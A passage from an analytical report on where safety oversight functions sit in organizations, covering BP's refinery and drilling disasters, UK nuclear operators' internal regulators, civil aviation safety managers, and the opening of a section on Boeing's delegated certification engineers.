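Before the explosion, BP's head of safety and its head of technology had agreed that the technology function was responsible for process safety. The head of safety therefore dealt mainly with other risks. By 2006 at least seven functions or senior posts had some role in refinery process safety, but the Baker Panel found "a number of weak process safety voices" with little influence on major decisions. Three executives in the delivery line made many of those decisions, and they also had to meet production and cost targets.

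BP had also lost much of its expertise after the merger, when it outsourced most of its refining technology work and several hundred engineers left. The group that gave refineries technical support shrank to as few as 35 people before BP decided it had gone too far and began rebuilding.

Each refinery sent in an annual safety report, which staff combined with reports from other refineries and then from other businesses. The combined results that reached the chief executive and the directors no longer showed each refinery separately. In 2004, three major accidents at Texas City killed three workers. The Chemical Safety Board found that a report to the chief executive about that year mentioned none of these accidents and praised "real advancements" in safety.

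The agency also concluded that the board of directors never heard about the three accidents. The Baker Panel's extracts suggest that this was not quite right, because one report to the directors' safety committee mentioned a fire at Texas City in early 2004. Another said that "widespread tolerance of non-compliance" with basic safety rules had not improved. The directors had general warnings, but not the figures that would have shown them which refinery had the worst safety problems.

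Senior refining executives knew much more. In 2002 they received a study that warned of a possible major accident after more than 80 leaks of oil or gas products in two years. In February 2005 Texas City's managers told two of them about the deaths, the budget cuts and a survey that had found that many people were worried about the plant's condition. The vice president for safety in refining later said that BP's leaders had considered intervening further but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

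Unlike NASA's safety staff, the refinery's had spoken up. In August 2004 the process safety manager told plant managers that Texas City accounted for over 90 percent of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year. On March 15, 2005, eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

### Structure, money or local leadership

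Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who advised the Chemical Safety Board on its investigation, blames the way BP was organized in his book *Failure to Learn* (2008). BP should already have learned the necessary lessons from earlier accidents, including three at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. But its decentralized structure left no strong central group of process safety specialists who could make refineries act on those lessons. Bonuses and cost targets drew managers' attention away from process safety. Hopkins thinks structure shapes culture, so he would not expect a campaign for better attitudes to achieve much without a change in who had power.

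The Grangemouth accidents support his argument. The British safety regulator found afterwards that decentralized management had made it harder for BP to develop a consistent strategy for preventing major accidents. In 2004 three BP engineers, including Texas City's process safety manager, published an article explaining that injury rates were a poor guide to process safety, but BP's leaders kept relying on those rates.

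Another possible explanation is that successive owners let an old refinery decay. Amoco, which had the central safety organization that BP later dismantled, still cut maintenance heavily in the 1990s and kept using the dangerous stack. A 2002 analysis for BP linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of falling maintenance spending. A central safety office with no influence over the budget might not have helped.

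Local leadership mattered as well. BP's five US refineries shared a corporate structure, but the Baker Panel found very different attitudes to safety among them. At Cherry Point in Washington State, 95 percent of employees in jobs related to process safety said the refinery encouraged people to raise concerns, compared with 67 percent at Toledo, Ohio. After three accidents in 1998 at the Carson refinery in California, its manager encouraged people to report problems and obtained money to fix them, and the refinery improved before BP bought it. Texas City had nine managers between 1997 and the panel's report, which made this kind of sustained effort difficult.

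These explanations account for the plant's condition better than Hopkins's does, but his explains why BP didn't fix the plant despite years of accurate warnings. Nobody outside the delivery line could restore the maintenance budget or shut the unit down until it was safe. Texas City also lacked managers like those at the best refineries, who made up for this lack of outside authority.

### Two attempts at a stronger center

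BP strengthened its central safety function after the Texas City explosion and again after the Gulf of Mexico blowout.

| | Before the explosion | After Texas City | After Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central function | Health, Safety, Security and Environment | Safety and Operations | Safety and Operational Risk |
| Head's reporting line | An executive below the chief executive | The chief executive | The chief executive |
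| Specialists in the businesses | Worked for local managers | Mostly worked for local managers, with advice from the center | Included experts who worked for the center |
| Main powers | Policy and audits | Standards, audits and coaching | Standards, audits and intervention in technical work |

John Mogford, who had led BP's internal investigation of Texas City, became head of the new Safety and Operations function. He had a five-year budget and planned to use full-time auditors, who would follow up on the problems they found. But BP said accountability for safety remained entirely with the delivery line. In May 2006 Mogford told the Baker Panel that the relationship between his function and the refining business's new safety group was "about 80 percent figured out".

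BP's technology group had a firmer kind of control, a form of technical authority. It wrote engineering standards, and only BP's most senior engineers could exempt a refinery from the most important ones. A separate standard covered keeping equipment sound, and any site that did not meet it by the end of 2008 would need an exemption from a senior executive or have to shut down. These rules could force a refinery to deal with a known departure from a standard, but they did not give safety staff a general power to stop dangerous work.

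The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) also wanted BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety. In 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator fined BP $87 million for failing to correct problems identified at the refinery after the explosion, according to OE Digital's *Macondo mess triggers BP shakeup*.

The second reform came in September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded. The incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a central safety function with its own experts in BP's refineries, exploration projects and other operations. According to BP's *Dudley Sets Up New Safety and Risk Unit* (2010), the function could intervene in all the company's technical activities. This was a form of dual reporting in which the experts answered to the center.

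A spokesman quoted in Claims Journal's *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit* (2010) said the head of the new safety unit would be more powerful than earlier safety chiefs because his representatives in each business could intervene. According to The Wall Street Journal (2010), specialists who found work that broke BP's standards could go straight to him, and he could stop the work.

The new head was Mark Bly, who had led BP's internal investigation of the blowout. He already ran Safety and Operations, but the new role gave him more power. Fortune's *A visit with BP's new CEO* (2011) reports that Dudley also made safety the only basis for bonuses in the last quarter of 2010. The function was fully operational by June 2011, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011).

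### Why the first reform did not prevent Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the crew of Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean, were preparing to leave the Macondo well. Pressure tests showed that the well was not sealed, but people from both companies explained the readings away and carried on. Gas rose to the rig and exploded. Executives from both companies were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. BP's managers had found the same kind of injury statistic reassuring at Texas City.

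The first reform had focused mainly on refineries. The Baker Panel examined only BP's US refineries and asked for an outside monitor to report on their progress for at least five years. BP's drilling managers had no equivalent monitor. The Safety and Operations function could set standards for drilling and audit the people who did it, but the delivery line could decide to continue after the pressure test without the agreement of anyone outside it.

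BP was too confident when it claimed in 2010 that the new system would have prevented the blowout because safety specialists could have vetoed the decisions that led to it. The people on the rig saw the readings and misunderstood them. A specialist on shore could not have vetoed a decision that nobody told him about, and one on the rig would still have had to recognize the danger. Requiring the crew to get an independent engineer's approval before accepting an unexpected test result might have done more than giving specialists a general power to intervene.

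Giving engineers more formal independence from operations managers was not enough either, because BP did not make clear who had final authority. Shortly before the Macondo blowout, BP had moved the engineers who planned its Gulf wells out of the operations managers' chain of command. Three days before the blowout, the manager in charge of Macondo's operations complained to his boss that the change had left him unsure what he was allowed to decide.

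Structure was therefore only part of the reason. It meant nobody independent had to approve continuing, but it does not explain why experienced people misread the test.

### Results since 2010

BP's annual reports give the number of "tier 1" process safety events, the most serious category of leaks and other releases under an American industry standard. There were 74 in 2011, 43 in 2012, 20 in 2013, 16 in 2018 and 26 in 2019.

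The early improvement was large and came soon after BP introduced the new function. But BP also changed its bonuses, spent heavily on repairs and sold many of its operations, including the Texas City and Carson refineries in 2013. A smaller company should have fewer leaks, and the totals do not show how much of the fall came from safer work. They are also weak evidence about the risk of another disaster. The Baker Panel had criticized BP for treating a one-year fall in serious incidents as a sign of progress, because process accidents are too rare for such short trends to be reliable.

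The head of Safety and Operational Risk had been part of BP's top team, but in 2020 Dudley's successor, Bernard Looney, reorganized the company, and his new 11-member leadership team had no executive whose main job was safety. BP could still keep safety specialists outside the delivery line, but they no longer had a dedicated advocate on the leadership team.

In September 2022, naphtha released at the BP-operated Toledo refinery caught fire and killed two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) links the fire to the Texas City explosion. Toledo had been one of the two weakest refineries in the Baker Panel's survey. A refinery with a known history of safety problems therefore still had a fatal process accident 12 years after BP created its central safety function in 2010, though one fire does not show that the reform failed.

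## UK nuclear operators and their internal regulators

British nuclear operators have less freedom than BP, which could decide how much independent safety oversight it wanted and change that at the next reorganization. Before they reorganize, nuclear operators must assess how the change could affect safety, and the state regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), can halt it. ONR also expects operators to have an internal regulator, a team of their own staff who inspect sites and challenge managers.

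Seventeen organizations ran or worked on Britain's 35 licensed nuclear sites when ONR commissioned a study of their safety culture, according to its *Safety culture assessment and improvement* (2025). In nuclear regulation, "duty holder" means an organization like these, not a named commander as in military aviation.

### Who checks what

Each site licence has 36 standard conditions. The table shows how they apply to six parts of an operator's organization, based on two ONR guides for inspectors, *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) and *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024).

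| Part | Job | What the licence conditions require |
|---|---|---|
| Operating line | Runs the plant and is responsible for its safety | Competent people appointed by the operator must control and supervise operations that may affect safety (condition 26) |
| Nuclear safety advisers | Help managers understand hazards and rules | Not required by name, but anyone whose work may affect safety must be qualified and experienced (12) |
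| Independent peer reviewers | Check safety cases they did not write | The operator must have adequate arrangements for assessing safety cases (14) and reviewing them periodically (15). ONR takes this to include independent challenge |
| Nuclear safety committee | Advises on safety questions that the operator refers to it | Required by name (13). At least one independent member must be at every meeting |
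| Internal regulator | Inspects sites and challenges decisions at every level | Not required by name, but the management system must give safety due priority (17), and ONR ordinarily expects an internal regulator or an equivalent |
| Board | Directs the company and receives the internal regulator's findings | The operator must provide enough money and staff to run the site safely (36) |

ONR distinguishes advice from challenge. A challenger makes managers explain or justify a decision. The challenger must have no responsibility for the activity or stake in it, and must not have helped plan it. An adviser who helped plan a cooling pump replacement therefore cannot also challenge the plan. On the Nimrod safety case, nobody had settled whether QinetiQ was advising or challenging.

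Advisers may be embedded in the teams they help, but ONR wants them to have a formal reporting line to the director accountable for nuclear safety, who can check the quality of their advice. This is a form of dual reporting. Internal regulators, by contrast, should not answer at all to the managers they check.

ONR expects peer review of every new safety case, and of changes to existing ones that may affect safety. It expects more effort where the hazard is greater. The reviewers can have other jobs in the company if they know the subject well enough. US Naval Reactors also relies on reviews by engineers with other jobs, but it has no separate internal regulator.

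### What the two guides ask for

The Safety Directors Forum, a group of senior safety executives from across the industry, publishes its own guide to internal regulation, *Independent Oversight* (2024), last updated in March 2025. Neither this guide nor ONR's binds operators, but ONR tells its inspectors to encourage operators to use the industry guide.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants the internal regulator to report directly to the most senior nuclear safety director and to have access to the board through that director. This makes the director a possible weak point, because the same person may oversee both the advisers who helped plan a job and the internal regulators who check it. ONR says operators may need separate teams for advice and challenge, but it does not ask for separate directors.

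The forum recommends that internal regulators be able to go anywhere, speak to anyone and look at anything they need. Whoever approved the internal regulator's mandate, such as the chief executive or the chair of the board, should approve any exceptions in writing. But the operator's leaders decide how much scrutiny they want. The forum acknowledges that an internal regulator's success depends on the directors' "appetite" for challenge, and sees little point in pushing for excellence at a company that aims only to comply with the law. A board that wants little scrutiny can therefore follow much of the guide and still get a weak internal regulator.

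Both guides call for people with enough knowledge and standing to question senior managers. The forum suggests hiring specialists and training them to inspect, training inspectors in a specialty, or bringing in outside experts. It has also helped set up a professional qualification. Internal regulators should not assess decisions they recently helped make.

The forum encourages larger operators to move internal regulators into operating jobs so that the regulators do not become stale or lose touch. It also suggests temporary postings of operating staff to internal regulation. It sets no minimum time for serving as an internal regulator. Rotation can improve regulators' knowledge but weaken their independence, because a regulator who expects to work for a plant manager next year has a reason to go easy on that manager.

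Neither guide requires an inspector to be based at every site, but the forum recommends that internal regulators make regular visits to workplaces, read operating logs and observe managers' meetings. An inspector based at a site can do this more easily than one who visits from headquarters. The forum suggests recruiting inspectors from outside the location they will inspect, to protect their independence.

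### Two untested pumps

Suppose the managers of a power station want to restart a reactor on Friday after several weeks of maintenance. An internal inspector based there reads the maintenance records and notices that technicians have postponed tests on two backup cooling pumps three times. The technicians' team lost a quarter of its staff in a recent round of job cuts, and a second round is due next month.

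She tells the maintenance manager immediately, before writing her report. Under the forum's suggested grading, this is an "issue", the most serious of three categories, because it involves a significant risk that someone must correct. Her colleagues review the draft report, and the manager has a chance to comment. He points out that the pumps have never failed and says the tests can wait until after the restart.

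The internal regulator's power to prevent the restart depends on how the operator has set up its approvals. ONR looks for arrangements that require the internal regulator's agreement before steps such as returning a plant to service. The forum describes a weaker check called concurrence, in which the internal regulator says whether it supports a decision, but the manager "remains ultimately responsible" for making it. For other work, ONR expects internal regulators to be able to advise managers to halt an activity. In their guides, neither ONR nor the forum asks operators to give internal regulators a general power to halt work themselves.

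The station director sides with the manager, so the head of the internal regulator sends him a letter of safety concern. ONR suggests that operators require a formal reply to such letters, and that managers record their reasons if they decide not to act. If the reply is unconvincing, the safety director can take the matter to the board. The forum wants the internal regulator to be able to go directly to the chief executive or a nominated board member if the normal chain fails. The board might order the tests before the restart, and ONR would expect the board to follow the work until it is finished.

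The forum also encourages internal regulators and ONR to talk in confidence, so the inspector could discuss the pumps with her ONR counterpart before the dispute reached the board. ONR can advise the operator or take enforcement action. It can also order the operator to halt the second round of job cuts, which would address one likely cause of the missed tests.

### Assessing a reorganization before making it

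That last power comes from licence condition 36, which ONR's *LC 36* sets out in full. Operators must classify changes to their structure or resources by importance to safety and document why each change is safe. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) describes four categories of change.

| Category | Example | ONR's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selling the operator, or outsourcing much of an important safety function | Must formally agree before the change goes ahead |
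| 2 | Making a safety team much smaller, or changing shift patterns | Gets at least 20 working days' notice, and can make the operator wait for its agreement |
| 3 | Making a small cut to a team | Can sample the operator's register of changes and call one in for review |
| 4 | Moving staff after a project ends | The same as for category 3 |

The operator categorizes a change by how much harm it could do if managers planned or executed it badly. The operator is not allowed to count safeguards it intends to add. Otherwise, managers could move a risky change into a lower category by promising extra training.

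ONR also warns against "salami slicing", in which an operator divides a major change into small ones that each look harmless. The chief of the logistics organization that supported the Nimrod never assessed how his many savings measures together affected safety. A nuclear operator should assess related changes together, including the risks during the transition. It should then watch for early signs of trouble, such as more overtime or a growing maintenance backlog. At the power station with the untested pumps, managers should have reconsidered the second round of cuts because of the backlog, before the inspector noticed the backlog.

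The rule covers safety staff as well as operating staff, because advisers and internal regulators count among the people an operator needs to run a site safely. ONR lists removing the head of safety from the executive team or board as a change that could harm safety. BP made such a change in 2020. A nuclear operator would have to assess it before going ahead.

ONR's control has limits. Its right to agree to the most important changes is a "derived" power, which comes from the operator's own arrangements and has no formal legal basis. ONR can legally halt a change, but it expects to do so rarely. It also doesn't routinely inspect operators' finances. Instead, it looks for signs such as unfilled jobs and late maintenance, which may appear only after a budget cut has affected the plant.

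ONR belongs to the working group that produces the industry's guidance on reorganizations. The latest edition is the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baselines and Management of Organisational Change* (2025). ONR inspectors treat arrangements that follow this guidance as sufficient to comply with the condition. Operators therefore have a clear standard, but ONR is less likely to notice a fault in guidance it helped produce.

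### Dounreay and the origin of the rule

In May 1998 a digger cut a power cable at Dounreay, a nuclear site in the far north of Scotland. The fuel-handling area lost power for 16 hours, according to The Irish Times' *`Chronic problems' at nuclear plant*. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated nuclear sites at the time, and Scotland's environmental regulator then audited how the site managed safety. The audit's terms of reference, which a minister gave to Parliament (Hansard, 1998), included the effects of "contractorisation", or moving work to contractors.

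The auditors found that Dounreay had more contract staff, had lost experienced workers and had blurred responsibilities for safety. They judged the site safe at the time but weakened by these changes, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The auditors made 143 recommendations. The operator, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, accepted that it needed a "culture change" and published an action plan that November, according to Hansard (1998). When the regulators issued their final report, the authority had done the work needed for 89 of the recommendations, and some of the others would take decades, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

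In 1999 HSE audited the two companies that held British Energy's nuclear site licences as they prepared to merge. Its inspectors examined whether the companies were keeping enough expertise and how they used contractors.

Condition 36 took effect in April 2000 and addressed many of the same problems. The timing suggests that the two audits helped bring it about, but ONR's guide to organizational change does not explain its origin. The condition now also applies to Dounreay, which ONR inspected in May 2024 to check whether a reorganization called "Fit For the Future" was affecting safety (ONR, *Dounreay*, 2024).

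### How well internal regulators work

There is little public evidence about whether internal regulators prevent accidents. Neither guide describes a case in which one stopped something dangerous, or in which one missed a hazard that later hurt someone. Nor does either guide rate operators' current internal regulators. Internal regulators report to their own directors, and neither guide requires operators to publish the findings. Successes are also hard to recognize, because if an inspector gets two pumps tested before a restart and they work, nobody can tell whether she prevented anything.

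The 1998 audit of Dounreay is the closest to a documented failure. Whatever internal checks the operator had, they did not stop the site from losing experienced people and confusing their duties. But the audit long predates both current guides, so it does not show how well a modern internal regulator would have done.

The forum asks internal regulators to record "missed opportunity events", which are significant problems that they missed but an incident investigation or outside inspection revealed. Counts of these events could help fill the gap. If operators published them for several years, outsiders could begin to compare internal regulators.

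Some of the other measures are less useful. The forum thinks that managers should reject almost none of an internal regulator's findings, and that the regulator should almost never need to escalate one. But rejections and escalations could be rare either because the inspectors are competent and the managers listen, or because the inspectors raise only what managers will accept.

### Duplication and dependence

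An internal regulator and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) may well inspect the same equipment. ONR regards some duplication as useful because one regulator may catch a problem that the other misses.

State regulators can miss serious problems too. In 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in the United States discovered that leaking coolant had corroded through six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel liner three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure coolant. Sugden (2024), in *Using Cultural “Warning Flags” within the Office for Nuclear Regulation*, notes that the American regulator had failed to put together information it already had.

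Sugden, an ONR inspector, says her agency now collects small signs of cultural trouble under nine headings, including "poorly managed change". In a trial, about 20 ONR staff covering two sites gathered around 30 observations a month, both good and bad. Internal regulators have also used the headings. This helps the two groups compare what they see, but if both rely on them, they may overlook the same things.

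The forum says that a good internal regulator allows ONR to stand back from detailed inspection, and ONR says that confidence in internal regulators helps it direct its own resources. This saves effort, but it also makes an internal regulator's mistakes more dangerous, because ONR is less likely to catch them.

The operating line may also stop checking its own work, a danger the Military Aviation Authority faces too. ONR tries to avoid this by keeping managers primarily responsible for safety and treating independent challenge as an addition to their own checks. The forum warns managers against routinely requesting independent assessments instead of doing their own oversight. It also wants other departments to investigate routine incidents and the internal regulator to examine how well they do it.

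These rules make clear who is responsible, but a busy maintenance manager may still skip a check if he expects an inspector to do it. An operator could look for this by tracking the share of faults that line staff find before the internal regulator does. If that share falls while the total number of faults stays about the same, managers may be relying too much on the inspectors.

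## Where civil aviation rules place the safety office

An airline's safety manager has a less adversarial job than a nuclear operator's internal regulator, who inspects and challenges the people who run the plant. The safety manager runs the system the airline uses to find and control its hazards, and advises the managers who have to act on them. Civil aviation rules hold the chief executive, or someone with similar power, accountable for the result.

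The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, calls this a safety management system and sets out its requirements in Annex 19 to the treaty that governs international aviation. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) lists four components: an organization sets a safety policy and provides resources for it, assesses and controls its risks, checks that the controls work, and trains and informs its staff. The requirement already covered international airlines, aircraft manufacturers, air traffic services and many airports. The amendment, which ICAO's council adopted in June 2025, extends it to certified heliports and international operators of remotely piloted aircraft. The change is due to apply from November 26, 2026.

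### Who does what

ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) divides safety work among three roles. The accountable executive, typically the chief executive, controls the money and staff, has the final say on safety issues, and can stop any operation. Line managers run departments such as flight operations and maintenance, and decide which risks in their departments are acceptable. The safety manager helps line managers identify and analyze hazards, tracks whether they fix problems, reports on safety performance, and gives independent advice.

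Under ICAO's manual, people can delegate responsibilities but not accountability. The manual is not entirely consistent about whether they can delegate risk decisions. One paragraph rules it out, but another lets lower-level managers accept risks up to a certain level. The most sensible reading is that the accountable executive must set the limits personally, and managers may decide within them. Managers must refer any risk above their limit to someone more senior.

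Suppose an airline with 600 employees has this organization chart.

| Post | Reports to | Job in the safety system |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, who is the accountable executive | The board | Sets risk limits, provides resources, and can stop any operation |
| Director of flight operations | The chief executive | Owns the risks of flying, up to a set limit |
| Director of maintenance | The chief executive | Owns the risks of maintenance, up to a set limit |
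| Safety manager | The chief executive | Runs the safety management system and advises everyone above |
| Compliance manager | The chief executive | Audits whether the airline follows the law and its own procedures |

Over two months, pilots file 14 reports of arriving too high and too fast at an airport surrounded by hills. The safety manager checks the flight data and finds that most of these approaches followed a shortcut offered by air traffic control. She recommends refusing the shortcut after dark, which would add six minutes to each flight.

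The director of flight operations decides. He can refuse the shortcut, try something else such as more training, or accept the risk if it is within his limit. If it is above that limit, the chief executive has to decide. The safety manager then monitors whether the number of fast approaches falls.

ICAO wants the safety manager to have no role in delivery where possible, though she should understand the work. If she also ran flight operations, she would have to find the money for those extra six minutes and judge whether her own department's training had worked. ICAO warns about both conflicts, and its example of competition for funding is a finance manager who is also the safety manager.

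But a safety manager who is kept out of operations cannot own the risk, because she does not control the pilots, the schedule or the fuel budget. ICAO says a manager's authority to accept risk should match their authority over resources. The reference page *Safety Manager* likewise makes line managers responsible for operational safety and the safety manager answerable for faults in the system itself. If the safety manager owned the risk, the director of flight operations could treat the fast approaches as her problem.

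ICAO gives the power to stop an operation to the accountable executive, not to the safety manager. This makes her position weaker than that of a nuclear internal regulator whose agreement the operator requires before a restart. If the director rejects her advice, she needs to be able to reach the chief executive.

### What the rules guarantee

ICAO sets Standards that its member countries are supposed to write into national law; it does not regulate airlines directly. A country is not bound by a Standard if it has told ICAO that its own rules differ. The manual is guidance on how to meet the Standards.

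In Europe, air operators must follow an EU regulation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes "acceptable means of compliance", which describe one way to satisfy the regulation, but an operator can propose another. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets its rules for safety management systems in Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, which is law.

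| Text | Legal force | Safety manager | Access to the accountable executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 19 | Binds countries that have not notified a difference | Every covered organization must appoint one | Its requirement to appoint her does not mention access |
| ICAO's manual | Guidance | Should stay out of delivery where possible | She is responsible to the accountable executive |
| EU regulation for air operators | Law | Not required by name | No specific right for a safety manager |
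| EASA's means of compliance | One accepted way to comply | Expected at larger or riskier operators | The compliance manager should have direct access |
| US Part 5 | Law | The organization must designate safety management staff | These staff must report to the accountable executive |

The manual's strongest wording is for organizations that split the safety manager's job among several people. One of them should take the lead, to keep "a direct and unequivocal reporting line to the accountable executive". *SMS Organisational Structure*, another reference page, goes further and says the safety manager must be "wholly independent of executive management" and answer to the same senior person as the other managers.

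The European rules protect the compliance manager better than the safety manager. Under EASA's means of compliance, the compliance manager should "have direct access to the accountable manager" (the European name for the accountable executive) and access to every part of the operator. The compliance manager should also not be one of the managers the operator nominates to keep areas such as flight operations within the rules.

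Britain kept a version of the European rules after it left the EU, but its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) uses softer language about the safety manager. Under UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1) Management system*, the safety manager "may communicate to the accountable manager all information, as necessary". This allows safety managers to raise concerns but does not require anyone to meet with them.

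British law sets a firmer duty for organizations that manage aircraft airworthiness. Under the UK CAA's *CAMO.A.305 Personnel requirements*, the accountable manager must ensure that safety and compliance staff "have direct access to keep him/her properly informed on compliance and safety matters". Because the duty falls on the executive, a safety manager who cannot get a meeting can point to a rule that the executive is breaking.

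In the US, a 2015 FAA rule required airlines to develop safety management systems. A 2024 amendment extended the rule, *14 CFR Part 5*, to operators of commuter, on-demand and some other paid passenger flights, and to companies that design and build aircraft, such as Boeing.

The FAA's amended Part 5 requires a safety office with access to top management, and it also makes all members of management responsible for identifying hazards and making sure controls work in their own areas. They must also advise the accountable executive on how well the safety management system performs. The director of flight operations therefore has a legal duty to report problems, even if the safety manager has already reported them.

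The accountable executive must have real power. Before the 2024 amendment, FAA's *Designation and responsibilities of required safety management personnel* required this executive to have final authority over operations, control the money and staff those operations needed, and keep ultimate responsibility for safety. An airline could not meet this requirement by giving the title to a safety director with a small budget. The executive also could not plead a lack of resources, which a British military duty holder sometimes can.

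Access is only one part of independence, and these rules protect the safety manager less than the Basel Committee recommends for a bank's chief risk officer, especially against dismissal. EASA says that replacing a safety manager under the European rules does not normally require the regulator's prior approval. Annex 19's requirement to appoint a safety manager is a single sentence that does not cover the manager's pay, budget or dismissal. A chief executive who dislikes the manager's advice could appoint a more agreeable replacement and still comply with that sentence.

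### Committees at the top and in the departments

ICAO recommends two levels of committee. The upper one, often called a safety review board, consists of the accountable executive and senior managers. It deals with policy, resources and overall performance, and checks whether managers carry out safety measures on time. The safety manager takes part as an adviser.

Below the review board, safety action groups deal with particular problems. Each group consists of managers and front-line staff, and a designated manager chairs it. At the airline with the fast approaches, the flight operations group might include two pilots who fly the route. They could point out that refusing the shortcut would make flights arrive just as the airport gets busy. The group would then work out how to change the procedure and check whether the change helped. If the change needed more aircraft or crew than the director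 could supply, the review board would take it up.

This structure addresses Woods's worry that a safety office can lose touch with operations. The safety manager hears objections before she makes a recommendation, and the people who must carry it out help design it. The director has to explain any refusal at the review board, in front of the chief executive and the other directors.

In the British version, however, the accountable manager chairs the review board and the heads of departments sit on it, while the safety manager only "may attend, as appropriate". If she is absent, the chief executive hears about the fast approaches from the director who decided to accept them.

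### Small operators and combined posts

A company with two helicopters and nine employees can hardly afford a full-time safety manager. A note in Annex 19 allows one person to combine the job with other duties if this creates no conflict of interest. Small organizations have too little safety data of their own to reveal trends, so ICAO suggests that they share data with similar companies. It also suggests that they hire outside auditors if nobody inside is independent enough.

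EASA treats an operator as "complex" if more than 20 full-time-equivalent staff work in the regulated activity. A smaller operator can count as complex if its work is risky, for example if it flies offshore or in mountains. At a non-complex operator, the accountable manager can also be the compliance manager if competent to do the job. One person may be both safety manager and compliance manager, provided the accountable manager gives both jobs enough resources.

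Even a complex European operator may be able to combine the safety manager's job with a senior operational one. EASA says no guidance prevents a nominated manager, such as the head of flight operations, from also being safety manager. The operator must decide whether one person can do both jobs, and the regulator then assesses the arrangement. Allowing this is hard to reconcile with ICAO's advice to keep the safety manager out of delivery. *Safety Manager* advises against giving the job to someone with direct operational responsibilities, even in small organizations.

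The United States is stricter with airlines. The eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* requires them to have qualified people serving full-time as director of safety and director of operations, or in equivalent posts. This makes it much harder for an airline to leave safety to its head of operations as a part-time duty.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how combining posts can weaken a safety office. One man held safety posts for Johnson Space Center, the Shuttle program and headquarters at the same time. He had the access to senior people that the aviation rules try to secure, but he was in effect assessing his own work, which is one of the conflicts ICAO describes. A second person with the same access could have questioned his conclusions, but would also have needed the means to test them.

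A large airline can easily split the posts, but a nine-person helicopter company may have to hire someone who knows less about the flying than the chief pilot. It would probably do better to let the chief pilot help with hazard analysis and pay an outsider to audit the results. ICAO also says that the effort should match the danger as well as the size of the company, so a small firm that flies workers to oil rigs has a weaker case for combining posts than one that gives sightseeing tours in good weather.

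### The production of documents

A safety manager who cannot order changes may end up mostly producing documents. ICAO lists 14 subjects for a safety management manual, including how the organization manages its documentation. It also expects records such as a hazard register, completed risk assessments, performance charts, audit reports, training records and committee minutes. EASA's sample checklist for small operators includes checking at least five flight plans and, where relevant, five load sheets. An operator could write the manual, keep the records and complete the checks without making a flight safer.

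In the aviation structure, the safety manager maintains the records while other people decide what to do about them. This makes it easier for managers to keep a safety office busy with trivial counting, as Woods warned they might. The director of flight operations could respond to the 14 reports by asking for a more detailed risk assessment, then another, while continuing to use the shortcut. Each assessment would look like progress in the safety manager's quarterly report.

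The best reply is that somebody has to combine scattered reports. Nobody at NASA did this with the O-ring records before the Challenger disaster. At the airline, each pilot saw one or two fast approaches, and only the safety manager saw all 14. A written record also shows who accepted a risk and when, which makes it harder for a director to claim that nobody warned him.

ICAO has also tried to discourage empty paperwork. It tells auditors to check whether a procedure exists and whether people follow it, and also to ask, "Is the purpose of the process or procedure being achieved consistently?" It warns that badly designed targets can lead people to pursue the number and forget why it mattered. EASA tells operators that they need not repeat information in several manuals.

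This advice helps only if managers act on what the safety office finds. An airline could check whether they do by sampling closed entries in its hazard register and asking what each one changed in the cockpit, the hangar or the schedule. If most led only to an updated document, the critics are right about that airline.

### Whether the placement prevents accidents

The rules show what regulators think works, but their wide adoption is not evidence that it does. Major airlines have to adopt much the same structure, so there are few without it to compare them with. They also adopt its parts at once, so if accidents fall after an airline appoints a safety manager, trains its staff, improves its reporting and sets up two committees, it is hard to tell how much the manager's place on the organization chart contributed.

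Part 5 applied to US airlines years before it applied to many charter operators, so researchers could check whether charter accidents fall faster than airline accidents once the charter companies adopt the system. But accidents are so rare that chance could hide a real improvement. Suppose charter operators normally have 20 fatal accidents in five years, and the system prevents a quarter of them, so the expected number falls to 15. If accidents occur independently, there is still about a one-in-eight chance of seeing 20 or more. If the system has no effect, there is about a one-in-six chance of seeing 15 or fewer.

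Europe's 20-person threshold might provide a better test of the safety manager's position. Operators with 18 and 23 employees probably do similar work, but EASA expects the full structure only from the larger one, unless the smaller one is unusually risky. Researchers could compare how quickly such companies fix known hazards, since these fixes happen often enough to measure. They would have to choose the hazards carefully, because falling injury rates reassured BP's managers while the danger of an explosion remained.

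## Boeing's safety engineers and delegated authority before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Some of Boeing's engineers have more power than an airline's safety manager, who can only advise the people who run its flights. Under an arrangement called delegated authority, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lets these engineers decide on its behalf whether parts of an aircraft meet its rules. Boeing employs them and needs their approvals, but in these decisions they must act for the government and independently of the company.

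Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Several engineers with delegated authority had known about problems with the software that brought both aircraft down but did not tell the FAA. By then, Boeing itself chose and managed these engineers, and its managers controlled most of their contact with the FAA.

### Two versions of delegated authority

Under the older version, the FAA appointed individuals as designated engineering representatives. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants. In 2005 the FAA created a company-wide version, Organization Designation Authorization, which gives authority to a company that then assembles a unit of employees to use it. Boeing received its authorization in 2009 and had about 1,500 representatives ten years later. The table draws on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's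 *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

| | Individual representatives | Company-wide authorization at Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The FAA appointed each person | Boeing appointed them, with little FAA involvement |
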